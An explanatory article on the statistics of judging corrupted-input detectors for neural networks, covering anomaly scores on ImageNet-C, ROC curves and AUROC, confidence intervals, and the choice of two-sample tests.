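# Statistical tests and AUROC for detecting corrupted inputs

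## Anomaly scores and the two questions they are asked to answer

A corrupted-input detector estimates whether noise, blur, compression, a faulty sensor or similar damage has altered an input to a machine-learning model. Most detectors compute one number per input, an anomaly score, which should be higher the less the input looks like the data the model was built for. Anyone who proposes such a score has to show that it separates damaged inputs from undamaged ones. As evidence, researchers usually offer either a p-value from a statistical test that compares two groups of scores, or the area under a ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random damaged input scores higher than a random undamaged one. The two are easy to confuse because both can be computed from the same list of scores.

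The LessWrong post *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution* is a small example of the problem. The poster wanted to find out which images a neural network "expects", given only the network's weights. The method was to alter an image slightly and measure how much the direction of the network's internal activations changed. A small change was supposed to mark an unfamiliar image, on the theory that training leaves less room in a network's internal representation for inputs unlike the training data. The poster compared ordinary photographs with ones scribbled on in an image editor. One reader replied that the difference between two of the pictures did not look like much, and that four images were too few to judge by. The reader also doubted the theory, because activations might well change quickly for some ordinary images and slowly for others. If so, the scores of ordinary photographs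 are widely spread, and the score of a scribbled one can fall in the middle of them. Four pictures give almost no idea of that spread.

Useful evidence would need many images of each kind, with the type and strength of the damage stated. Another commenter linked to a paper that does roughly this. In *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Lee and AlRegib (2020) measured how much a network's weights would need to change if an image were given an artificial label marking every class as present. They reported an AUROC for each corruption type at each of five severities. For noise on small everyday photographs, it was 99.95% at the mildest severity. For noise on traffic signs, it was 50.2% at the mildest severity, which is about chance, and 94.8% at the strongest. Four pictures could have come from a test with an AUROC anywhere in that range.

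However, these figures do not quite answer the forum poster's question. Lee and AlRegib trained a small classifier on 40% of their gradient measurements, both clean and corrupted, so the detector was trained on examples of the corruption it had to detect. A follow-up, *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023), found that the photograph scores were so close to the maximum that a fuller comparison of methods was needed. On the traffic signs, 23 of the paper's 60 comparisons with a rival method showed no statistically significant difference.

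### Clean, corrupted and out-of-distribution inputs

A clean input comes from the reference distribution, which is the one the model was built for. A corrupted input has been damaged in some way. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from any distribution other than the reference one. Distribution shift is any difference between the distributions of reference and new inputs, and corruption is one of its causes.

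The usual source of corrupted images is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Their recipe has 15 corruption types in four categories:

| Category | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
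| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 damaged versions of the validation set. Hendrycks and Dietterich added variation within a severity where they could, so the fog differs from image to image. They also saved all the results as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise has a little compression damage too. They designed the collection to measure how far a classifier's accuracy falls under damage, and researchers later used it to test detectors.

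A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but a photograph of an animal the classifier wasn't trained to recognize has no correct label among its classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) define this difference formally in *ImageNet-OOD*. In a covariate shift, the distribution of images P(x) changes while P(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. In a semantic shift, the new images belong to classes that had probability zero in training.

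Researchers disagree about whether "out-of-distribution" (OOD) covers both unknown categories and damaged images of known ones. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detectors, count a blurry dog as in-distribution because a good classifier should still recognise it. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also reserve the term for unknown categories and assign perceptual oddities to the neighbouring field of anomaly detection. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that earlier work had either left covariate-shifted images out of the test or treated them as OOD. The broader sense is the useful one for a detector of damage, because such a detector should flag the blurry dog.

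The choice has a large effect on the results. In the *ImageNet-OOD* experiments, a common score based on the classifier's confidence ranked an unknown-class image as more anomalous than a clean ImageNet image in 79.8% of pairs, averaged over 13 networks. This fell to 55.5% when corrupted images from ImageNet-C replaced the clean ones. The score responded to corruption about as strongly as to new classes, which is a failure if the goal is to detect new classes but may be useful if the goal is to detect corruption.

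Severe corruption can damage an image so much that its label no longer applies. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for steering image models, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because it alters the images too drastically, while *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies all 15 corruptions at that severity. The reference data may also already contain the same kinds of damage. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that image collections scraped from the web are full of blur and compression artefacts, so most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution for a model trained on them. A blurred photograph is therefore unusual only relative to a particular dataset, and a report of a detector's performance should specify which one.

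### Three common scores

A classifier's last layer gives each class k a number fₖ(x), its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one: pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)). The simplest anomaly score is one minus the largest of them:

s(x) = 1 − maxₖ pₖ(x)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline. They acknowledged its weakness, reporting that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, which is an anomaly score of only 0.09.

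The energy score keeps some information that the softmax throws away. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

E(x) = −T · log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)/T)

where T is a temperature constant, here set to 1, and higher energy means more anomalous. To see the difference, take a classifier with three classes. Logits of 10, 0 and 0 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 5, −5 and −5, because adding a constant to every logit cancels in the softmax. The energies are about −10 and −5. Liu and colleagues show a real pair of this sort: an ordinary test image and a photograph of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. That pair explains the mechanism well enough. As evidence that the score works in general it is no better than the forum post's four pictures, and Liu and colleagues went on to test six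 OOD datasets.

Mahalanobis distance uses the network's internal features in place of its outputs. Write h(x) for the activations in the layer before the last. For each class k, average h over the training images of that class to get a mean μₖ, and compute one covariance matrix S that all classes share. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean:

D(x) = minₖ (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ)

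Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives more weight to distance in directions where training images of the same class hardly vary. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method and wrote the score with a minus sign, as a measure of confidence. Flipping the sign makes higher scores mean more anomalous inputs.

The softmax and energy scores need only a classifier's outputs. Mahalanobis distance also needs labelled training images, which is why the forum poster dismissed it. But even a score that can be computed without training images has to be tested on clean and corrupted images, because a plausible formula does not guarantee that the score rises with damage. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues ran seven detection methods on untrained networks with random weights, for which no image is more familiar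 than any other. The methods still gave badly blurred images higher anomaly scores than clean ones, and badly noisy images lower scores.

### Thresholds and the table of counts

A score becomes a detector when someone picks a threshold t and flags every input that scores above it. On a test set with known answers, the results fit in a table of four counts. Suppose the set has 1,000 corrupted and 1,000 clean images:

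| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 500 true positives | 500 false negatives |
| Clean | 159 false positives | 841 true negatives |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of corrupted inputs that the detector flags, TP / (TP + FN), here 500/1,000 or 50%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags, FP / (FP + TN), here 159/1,000 or about 16%. Raising the threshold can lower both rates but cannot raise either. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither depends on how common corruption is in the test set.

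"Positive" here means corrupted, which matches the convention of Zhang and colleagues in *OpenOOD v1.5*. Liu and colleagues count normal inputs as positive, so a true positive rate of 95% in their tables means that the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs. That rate does not measure how many abnormal inputs the detector catches.

### The null hypothesis and the p-value

A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, an assumption that the data might contradict. For anomaly scores, the null hypothesis is that clean and corrupted inputs have the same score distribution. The tester picks a statistic that measures the difference between the two groups, such as the gap between their averages, and calculates the p-value, which is the probability of getting a value at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The American Statistical Association defined it similarly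 in *The ASA Statement on p values* (2016), as a probability "under a specified statistical model".

In the forum example, the reader who complained about the four images was right, however good the score is. Suppose the images are four different photographs, two clean and two scribbled on, and both scribbled ones get the higher scores. There are six possible pairs of top-scoring photographs, all equally likely under the null hypothesis if there are no ties. The p-value for a perfect result is therefore 1/6, or about 0.17, and no ranking of four such photographs could give a smaller one. With five of each kind, there are 252 possibilities, and a perfect result has a p-value of about 0.004.

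Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists the six principles in the American Statistical Association's statement on p-values. Two of them are that a p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true and that it does not measure the size of an effect.

### Two questions about one set of scores

A p-value is used to judge whether two groups of inputs differ in distribution, but a user of a detector often wants to know whether a single input can be classified as corrupted from its score. A difference between the groups does not guarantee this, because their scores can have different averages and still overlap almost completely, in which case no threshold will sort individual inputs well. Detecting a group difference can be useful in itself, for instance to an engineer who wants to know whether a whole batch of images from one camera has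 shifted. However, even if the scores of two groups have the same distribution, the inputs may differ in some way that the score does not capture.

In one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, the anomaly scores of two groups of words differed beyond reasonable doubt, but the score was still a bad guide to which group any single word came from. The experiment used a program that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text, and tried to pick out words that came from blogs. The AUROC was 61%, where guessing gives 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported that this AUROC, like all the others in their experiments, differed from chance "with high statistical significance". But a rough scale in a footnote to the paper, which they call debatable, rates anything between 60% and 70% as "Poor".

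A simple model makes it possible to put numbers on both questions. Let the scores of clean inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the scores of corrupted inputs follow the same distribution moved up by d. The separation d is then the gap between the two averages, in standard deviations. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, a threshold t gives

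FPR = 1 − Φ(t)  and  TPR = 1 − Φ(t − d)

The table above shows the average counts this model predicts for d = 1 and t = 1. In the model, the first question is only whether d differs from zero, so the answer is yes for both d = 0.1 and d = 4. But these two separations give very different results for single inputs. With d = 0.1 and a threshold of 1, the detector flags about 184 of every 1,000 corrupted inputs and 159 of every 1,000 clean ones, so a flag is very little evidence that an input is corrupted. With d = 4 and a threshold of 2, it flags about 977 of every 1,000 corrupted inputs and 23 of every 1,000 clean ones.

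Real scores may not follow a normal curve. One minus the maximum softmax probability, for example, cannot be negative, and for a confident classifier most clean values are close to zero. Corruption can change the spread of the scores as well as their average. The value of d also never depends on the score alone. Lee and AlRegib's traffic-sign results rose from chance level to 94.8% as the noise grew stronger, with the same method and the same kind of noise.

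## How a ROC curve is built and what its area measures

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a detector's true positive rate and false positive rate at every threshold. *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011), which describes a software package for drawing and comparing ROC curves, reports that engineers first used them to judge the detection of radar signals. Psychologists and radiologists began using them soon afterwards.

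### A curve from ten scores

Suppose a detector gives these scores to ten images:

- Clean: 1, 2, 3, 5, 8
- Corrupted: 4, 5, 6, 7, 9

One clean and one corrupted image tie at 5. The detector flags every image that scores above the threshold t. Lowering t from 9 to 0 flags the images in this order:

| t | Newly flagged | FPR | TPR | TPR − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | corrupted 9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
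| 7 | clean 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 6 | corrupted 7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | corrupted 6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | clean 5 and corrupted 5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | corrupted 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | clean 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | clean 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | clean 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The ROC curve joins these points, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. Each corrupted image moves the curve up by a fifth, and each clean image moves it to the right by a fifth. No threshold can separate the two images that score 5, so at that score the curve moves diagonally, up and to the right.

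We can find the area under the curve by adding up vertical strips. Between FPR 0 and 0.2, the curve is at height 0.2, so the area is 0.04. Between 0.2 and 0.4, it climbs from 0.6 to 0.8, so the strip is a trapezoid with an average height of 0.7 and an area of 0.14. From 0.4 to 1, the height is 1 and the area is 0.6. The AUROC is the total, 0.78.

Counting pairs of one clean and one corrupted image gives the same area. Five clean and five corrupted images make 25 pairs. The corrupted image with score 4 outscores three clean ones. The one with score 5 also outscores three and ties with a fourth, which adds half a pair for a total of 3.5. The images with scores 6 and 7 outscore four each, and the one with score 9 outscores all five. The sum is 19.5 out of 25 pairs, or 0.78.

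### Why the area equals a count of pairs

The two methods agree for any set of scores. Take n clean and m corrupted inputs, and go through the distinct scores from the highest down. At a score v, let c be the number of clean inputs with exactly that score, a the number of corrupted inputs with exactly that score, and h the number of corrupted inputs with higher scores. As the threshold passes v, the curve moves right by c/n and climbs from h/m to (h + a)/m. The strip under this piece of the curve has

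area = (c/n) · (h + a/2)/m = (ch + ca/2) / (nm)

The product ch is the number of pairs in which a corrupted input outscores one of the clean inputs at v, and ca is the number of tied pairs at v. Adding up the strips for all the scores gives

AUROC = U / (nm)

where U is the number of pairs in which the corrupted input scores higher, plus half the number of ties. U is the Mann–Whitney count, on which a two-sample test of the same name is based.

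Listing every pair would be slow with thousands of images. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, use a shortcut based on ranks. They rank all n + m inputs together from lowest to highest score, and give tied inputs the average of their ranks. The AUROC is the average rank of the corrupted inputs minus that of the clean ones, with this difference divided by n + m and then added to one half. In the example, the average rank is 4.1 for the clean inputs and 6.9 for the corrupted ones, so the AUROC is 2.8/10 + 0.5 = 0.78.

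Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, checked the identity on 109 CT images, which one reader had rated on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Counting pairs and adding up trapezoids both gave an area of 0.893. A smooth curve, fitted on the assumption that the reader's suspicions follow normal distributions, had an area of 0.911. The difference comes from the coarse scale, on which about a tenth of the normal–abnormal pairs tied. Ties produce straight segments, which run below a smooth curve. Most anomaly scores are much finer than a five-point scale, but one minus the maximum softmax probability can round to exactly zero for many images if the classifier is very confident.

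The pair count also shows why AUROC is the chance that a random corrupted input outscores a random clean one, with a tie counting as half. This matches an experiment in which a person sees two images, knows that exactly one is damaged and has to pick it. Hanley and McNeil stress that the result needs no assumption about the shape of either score distribution. A detector in use has a harder task, because it normally gets one input at a time and can compare that input's score only with a threshold.

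If clean and corrupted scores follow normal distributions with equal spread and means d standard deviations apart, a random corrupted score minus a random clean one has mean d and standard deviation √2, in the same units. The AUROC is then Φ(d/√2). Separations of 0.1, 1 and 4 give AUROCs of 0.53, 0.76 and 0.998.

AUROC is the same whichever class a paper calls positive, as long as the score is negated when the classes are swapped. Hendrycks and Gimpel show this for a related task, predicting a classifier's mistakes. They write S for the score of a correctly classified input and E for that of a misclassified one, and note that P(S > E) = P(−E > −S). Swapping the classes without negating the score gives one minus the correct value.

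### What rescaling leaves unchanged

The pair count depends only on the order of the scores. If T is a strictly increasing function, then T(x) > T(y) exactly when x > y, and equal scores stay equal, so applying T to every score leaves U, AUROC and the whole ROC curve unchanged. *A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem* (2023) lists this invariance among the basic properties of ROC curves. Detectors can therefore be compared without converting their scores to a common scale, even though softmax scores lie between 0 and 1, energies can be negative and Mahalanobis distances have no upper limit.

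The function has to be strictly increasing, because one that is flat anywhere can create ties. For example, capping the ten example scores at 6 raises the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.80. The clean image that scored 8 now ties with the corrupted images that scored 6, 7 and 9. The ties with the first two each add half a pair to U, and the tie with the third subtracts half a pair.

AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it does not measure how far apart they are. If the corrupted image that scored 9 had scored 9,000, it would be unmistakable, but the AUROC would still be 0.78. AUROC also does not measure where the scores lie. If a change in the camera's software added 3 to every score, the AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold of 3, which used to flag seven of the ten images, would flag all of them. A high AUROC also does not mean that a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of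 corruption. For this reason, *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) describes the quantity that AUROC measures as "potential" predictive ability.

### The largest gap between the two rates

The last column of the table above, TPR − FPR, is the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A score that carries no information about corruption has a curve along that diagonal, apart from chance variation. Let F₀(t) and F₁(t) be the shares of clean and corrupted inputs that score t or less. Then

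TPR − FPR = (1 − F₁(t)) − (1 − F₀(t)) = F₀(t) − F₁(t)

The largest value of this difference over all thresholds is the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two sets of scores. Medical researchers call it the Youden index. In the example it is 0.6, at a threshold of 3, where the detector flags all five corrupted images and two of the five clean ones. The two-sided version takes the largest gap in either direction, so the largest gap may be at a threshold where the detector flags clean inputs more often than corrupted ones.

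AUROC depends on the average of the same gap, TPR − FPR. *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) shows that AUROC equals one half plus this average, with each threshold weighted by how many inputs score near it. For the ten example scores the average is 0.28, which again gives an AUROC of 0.78.

The AUROC is an average and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is a maximum, so they can rank two detectors differently. Clean scores of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 with corrupted scores of 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 also have an AUROC of 0.78, but their largest gap is only 0.4. Still, an AUROC, a Mann–Whitney test and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on one set of scores all summarize the same curve. Baddeley, Rubak and colleagues (2025), in *ROC curves for spatial point patterns and presence-absence data*, warn against treating such closely connected techniques as independent evidence.

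### The limit set by total variation distance

How high the AUROC can go depends on how much the two score distributions overlap. Total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of values. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. "All scores above t" is one such set of values, so TPR − FPR can't exceed TV at any threshold. This means that

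TPR ≤ min(FPR + TV, 1)

The highest possible curve therefore starts at height TV, climbs parallel to the diagonal until it reaches 1, at FPR = 1 − TV, and stays there. The area under it is

(1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV) + TV = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

and no AUROC can be larger. With TV = 0.2 the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) derives the bound for detectors of machine-written text and credits it to earlier work by Sadasivan and colleagues. The proof does not depend on the data being text. *Lower Bounds on Information Requirements for Causal Network Inference* (2021) gives an older bound of the same form, which it attributes to Shapiro, with √(1 − ρ²) in place of TV, where ρ is another measure of overlap.

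Chakraborty and colleagues state the bound for the distributions of the inputs themselves, so it holds for every possible score. If the TV between clean and corrupted images were 0.2, no detector that judges one image at a time could have an AUROC above 0.68. Computing a score from an image can lose information but cannot add any, so the TV between the scores is never larger than the TV between the images and may be far smaller. If a detector of obvious noise has a low AUROC, its score probably discards the evidence of that noise.

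The AUROC of actual scores is usually below the limit. For example, two normal distributions with equal spread have a TV of 0.2 when d is about 0.51, and their AUROC is 0.64. A large TV does not guarantee a high AUROC. If corruption leaves the average score unchanged but triples the standard deviation, corrupted scores are often very high or very low, and TV is about 0.48, but AUROC is exactly 0.5. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.24, half of TV, because a single threshold can use only one of the two tails. *Transformation models for ROC analysis* (2022) equates the Youden index with total variation distance, but the two are equal only in simpler cases, such as two normal distributions with the same spread.

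TV is also hard to estimate. If no corrupted score in a sample exactly equals a clean one, the TV between the two sets of scores is 1, however similar the underlying distributions are. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance doesn't have this problem. It can replace TV in the bound because the proof uses only a fixed upper limit on TPR − FPR. With this substitution, the bound for the ten example scores is 0.92.

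### How uncertain an estimated AUROC is

An AUROC from a test set is an estimate, and another sample of images would give a somewhat different one. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for its standard error that needs only the estimate A and the two group sizes:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (nm)

Q₁ is the chance that two random corrupted inputs both outscore one random clean input, and Q₂ is the chance that one random corrupted input outscores two random clean ones. They account for dependence among the nm pairs, since a single clean image with an unusually high score puts many pairs in the wrong order. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). These formulas assume exponential score distributions, but Hanley and McNeil found that other shapes changed the standard error very little.

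Take an AUROC of 0.75 from 50 clean and 50 corrupted inputs. Then Q₁ = 0.6, Q₂ = 0.643 and A² = 0.5625, so

SE² = (0.1875 + 49 × 0.0375 + 49 × 0.0804) / 2,500 ≈ 0.00239

The standard error is about 0.049. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about 0.65 to 0.85, or from "Poor" to "Good" on Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale. Four times as many images of each kind would halve the standard error. Adding only clean images helps much less. With 5,000 clean images and the same 50 corrupted ones, the standard error is still 0.040, which matters if examples of a real sensor fault are scarce.

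*Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) proposed a method that estimates the standard error of the area from the scores, without assuming that they follow a particular distribution. The method computes the share of clean inputs that each corrupted input outscores, and the share of corrupted inputs that outscore each clean input, counting ties as half. The squared standard error is the variance of the corrupted inputs' shares divided by m, the number of corrupted inputs, plus the variance of the clean inputs' shares divided by n, the number of clean inputs.

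In the ten-image example, the corrupted images' shares are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 1, with a variance of 0.022. The clean images' shares are 1, 1, 1, 0.7 and 0.2, with a variance of 0.122. The standard error is √(0.022/5 + 0.122/5), or about 0.17. More than half of the squared standard error comes from the one clean image that scored 8.

The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. A program draws n clean and m corrupted scores at random from the observed ones, with replacement, and computes their AUROC. It repeats this many times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Robin and colleagues' package draws 2,000 samples by default, though they advise 10,000 for a fair estimate of the second significant digit. A variant called BCa corrects the range for bias and skew. In simulations for *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), BCa intervals contained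 the true AUROC more often than plain bootstrap intervals did at all nine sample sizes tested.

Simpler confidence intervals are less reliable when the test set is small or the AUROC is high. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives the ten-image example a standard error of 0.15 and an interval from 0.48 to 1.08, although an AUROC cannot exceed 1. Kottas and colleagues simulated small studies and found that, with 40 inputs in total and a true AUROC of 0.9, three common nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 90% of the time.

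An interval computed for log(A/(1 − A)) and then converted back kept its coverage close to 95%, and it always lies between 0 and 1. With the same standard error, the interval for the ten images runs from 0.38 to 0.95. In simulations of credit scores, *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009) found that bootstrap intervals were less accurate than intervals based on the normal distribution when there were 20 or fewer defaulters. With 25 or more, the differences were negligible.

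All of these methods, in their basic form, treat the inputs as independent. Collections of corrupted images often break that assumption because they contain many damaged copies of each photograph. Applying 15 corruptions to 50 photographs makes 750 images, but if some photographs get high scores under every kind of damage, the 750 scores carry much less information than scores from 750 different photographs would. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, a study of repeated blood tests on pigs, measured this effect in simulations. When scores varied a lot between subjects, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true AUROC only 63% to 82% of the time. One remedy is to resample by photograph, keeping all the clean and damaged versions of each one together.

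A confidence interval also accounts only for random variation in which test inputs were sampled. Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, point out that an OOD detector's performance can vary considerably within one dataset, depending on how researchers split the data into training and test sets. An interval of 0.65 to 0.85 for one network and one type of blur does not indicate how well the same method would work with a retrained network or another type of blur.

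### Comparing two detectors on the same inputs

Researchers usually test a new detector on the same images as an older one. The two AUROCs then share much of their random error. If the test set happens to contain many badly damaged images, both will come out high, and the difference between them will be steadier than either value alone. The standard error of the difference has to take this into account:

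SE(A₁ − A₂) = √(Var(A₁) + Var(A₂) − 2 Cov(A₁, A₂))

If each detector had its own separate test images, the covariance would be zero and the last term would vanish.

Suppose two detectors have AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.80 on the same 50 clean and 50 corrupted images. Their confidence intervals, 0.65 to 0.85 and 0.71 to 0.89, overlap substantially. If the two estimates are treated as independent, their difference has a standard error of 0.066 and a p-value of 0.45. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error falls to 0.021 and the p-value to about 0.02. Readers can't calculate this correlation from the published AUROCs and intervals, because it depends on both detectors' scores for each image.

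DeLong and colleagues designed their method to compare the AUROCs of two detectors run on the same images. For each image, the method computes the share of images in the other class that each detector ranks correctly against it. The covariance between the two detectors' shares is used to estimate the covariance between their AUROCs, which is needed for the variance of the difference. A paired bootstrap also accounts for this covariance, by repeatedly resampling the images and computing the difference between the two AUROCs on each sample.

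Ignoring the pairing also distorts estimates of how many cases an experiment needs. Hanley and McNeil calculated that to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90, a researcher needs 176 normal and 176 abnormal cases for each method. They warned that these numbers apply only when each method has its own set of cases. If both methods score the same cases and their errors are strongly correlated, the researcher needs far fewer.

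## Choosing a two-sample test for the scores

Two-sample tests can give very different p-values for the same two sets of scores, usually because they have different null hypotheses. Some tests compare only averages, while others respond to any difference between the distributions. A researcher should decide which kind of difference matters, and pick the test, before looking at the results. All the tests assume that the inputs are independent of one another, except in paired designs.

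### Means, ranks and whole distributions

Welch's t-test compares average scores. Take n clean scores with mean x̄₀ and variance s₀², and m corrupted scores with mean x̄₁ and variance s₁². The statistic is the gap between the means, divided by its standard error:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₀) / √(s₀²/n + s₁²/m)

Welch's t-test has the null hypothesis that the two population means are equal. Unlike Student's t-test, it does not assume equal variances. It does assume normal distributions, but this matters little in large samples. Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, drew samples of 1,000 from heavily skewed distributions with equal means, and the test gave p < 0.05 about 5% of the time, as it should.

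A more serious problem for anomaly scores is that a few extreme values can dominate a mean. In the ROC example, the five clean images score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 and the five corrupted images score 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, so t is 1.59 and the p-value is 0.16. If the top corrupted score were 9,000, the gap between the means would grow from 2.4 to about 1,800. But t would fall to 1.00 and the p-value would rise to 0.37, because the outlier increases the standard error by a larger factor than it increases the gap.

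The Mann–Whitney test uses the pair count U, so in effect it tests whether AUROC differs from 0.5. Changing a score of 9 to 9,000 makes no difference to the result. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten images to call corrupted. In 44 of them, U is at least as far from its middle value of 12.5 as the observed 19.5, so the p-value is 44/252, or about 0.17. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* notes that the p-value always exceeds 0.05 when there are seven or fewer observations in total.

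The same article describes Mann–Whitney as a test of medians, which is right only if the two distributions have the same shape. Fagerland compared skewed distributions that had equal means and equal medians but standard deviations that differed by 10%. With 1,000 values in each group, the Mann–Whitney test rejected its null hypothesis in 99% of samples from one family of distributions and 28% from another. The test was working correctly. In the first family, a random value from one distribution was lower than a random value from the other 56% of the time, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.56.

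A detector's threshold separates inputs by the order of their scores, so the chance that a corrupted input outscores a clean one is more relevant to evaluating a detector than the difference in mean scores. Fagerland recommends the t-test for large studies because most of them aim to compare means, which suits medical trials better than detectors.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test has the broadest null hypothesis of the three, that the two distributions are identical. Its two-sided statistic, D, is the largest gap in either direction between the cumulative curves of the two groups.

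In large samples, D is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)). This threshold is 0.27 for two groups of 50 and 0.061 for two groups of 1,000. The formula assumes no tied scores, and many ties make the p-value too large.

The KS test can detect any difference between two score distributions if it has enough data, but it may need a lot. Suppose one in 100 of the new inputs is damaged and the rest are clean. However extreme the damaged inputs' scores are, D cannot exceed 0.01 in the long run, and a gap of that size becomes significant only with about 37,000 inputs in each group.

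A permutation test works with any of these statistics, or with one that the researcher invents. If the two groups have the same distribution, the labels "clean" and "corrupted" are arbitrary, so shuffling them shows how large the statistic can get by chance. Calignano, Perugini and colleagues (2026), in *How do my distributions differ?*, give the usual formula. With B random shuffles,

p = (number of shuffles with a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one + 1) / (B + 1)

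The test does not require a particular distribution, but the number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compared several tests on samples of 20,000 points, using 60 to 80 shuffles. Under this formula, 80 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/81, or about 0.012, however different the samples are.

A permutation test also detects only the differences that its statistic is sensitive to. Calignano and colleagues note that a permutation test based on the t-statistic has little or no power (the chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false) against a difference in spread alone.

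### When only the spread changes

Suppose the clean and corrupted scores both follow normal distributions with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for the clean scores and 2 for the corrupted ones. This could happen if some kinds of corruption raise the score and others lower it, as blur and noise did in Yang and colleagues' untrained networks.

The means are equal, so Welch's test gives a significant result only about 5% of the time, however many inputs there are. AUROC is exactly 0.5, and with 1,000 inputs in each group, the Mann–Whitney test gives a significant result about 6% of the time.

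The KS test gives a completely different answer. The two cumulative curves are furthest apart at scores of −1.36 and 1.36, where

D = Φ(1.36) − Φ(0.68) = 0.913 − 0.752 ≈ 0.16

A distance of 0.16 has a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹ with 1,000 inputs per group, but about 0.54 with 50 per group. It becomes significant at roughly 142 per group.

These results are all correct, and together they suggest how to improve the detector. A threshold of 1.36 flags 25% of corrupted inputs and 9% of clean ones, while a very low threshold does worse than chance. Replacing each score with its absolute value raises the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.70.

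The Mann–Whitney test's 6% rejection rate is slightly too high because its p-value is usually calculated by assuming that the two distributions are identical, whereas here the AUROC is 0.5 but the spreads differ. The error grows when the group with the wider spread is small. With 1,000 clean and 100 corrupted inputs, the test would reject about 13% of the time. Dividing AUROC − 0.5 by DeLong and colleagues' standard error avoids the problem in large samples, because their method estimates each group's contribution to the variance separately.

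Calignano and colleagues simulated 180 conditions, with up to 500 values per group. One group always came from a standard normal distribution, and the other varied in mean, skew and standard deviation. The KS test had good power from about 100 values per group, while tests of means and ranks lacked adequate power even in large samples. The comparison is a little unfair to the Mann–Whitney test, because they count equal centres with unequal spreads as a case where it should reject, even though they state its null hypothesis as equal chances of either group scoring higher.

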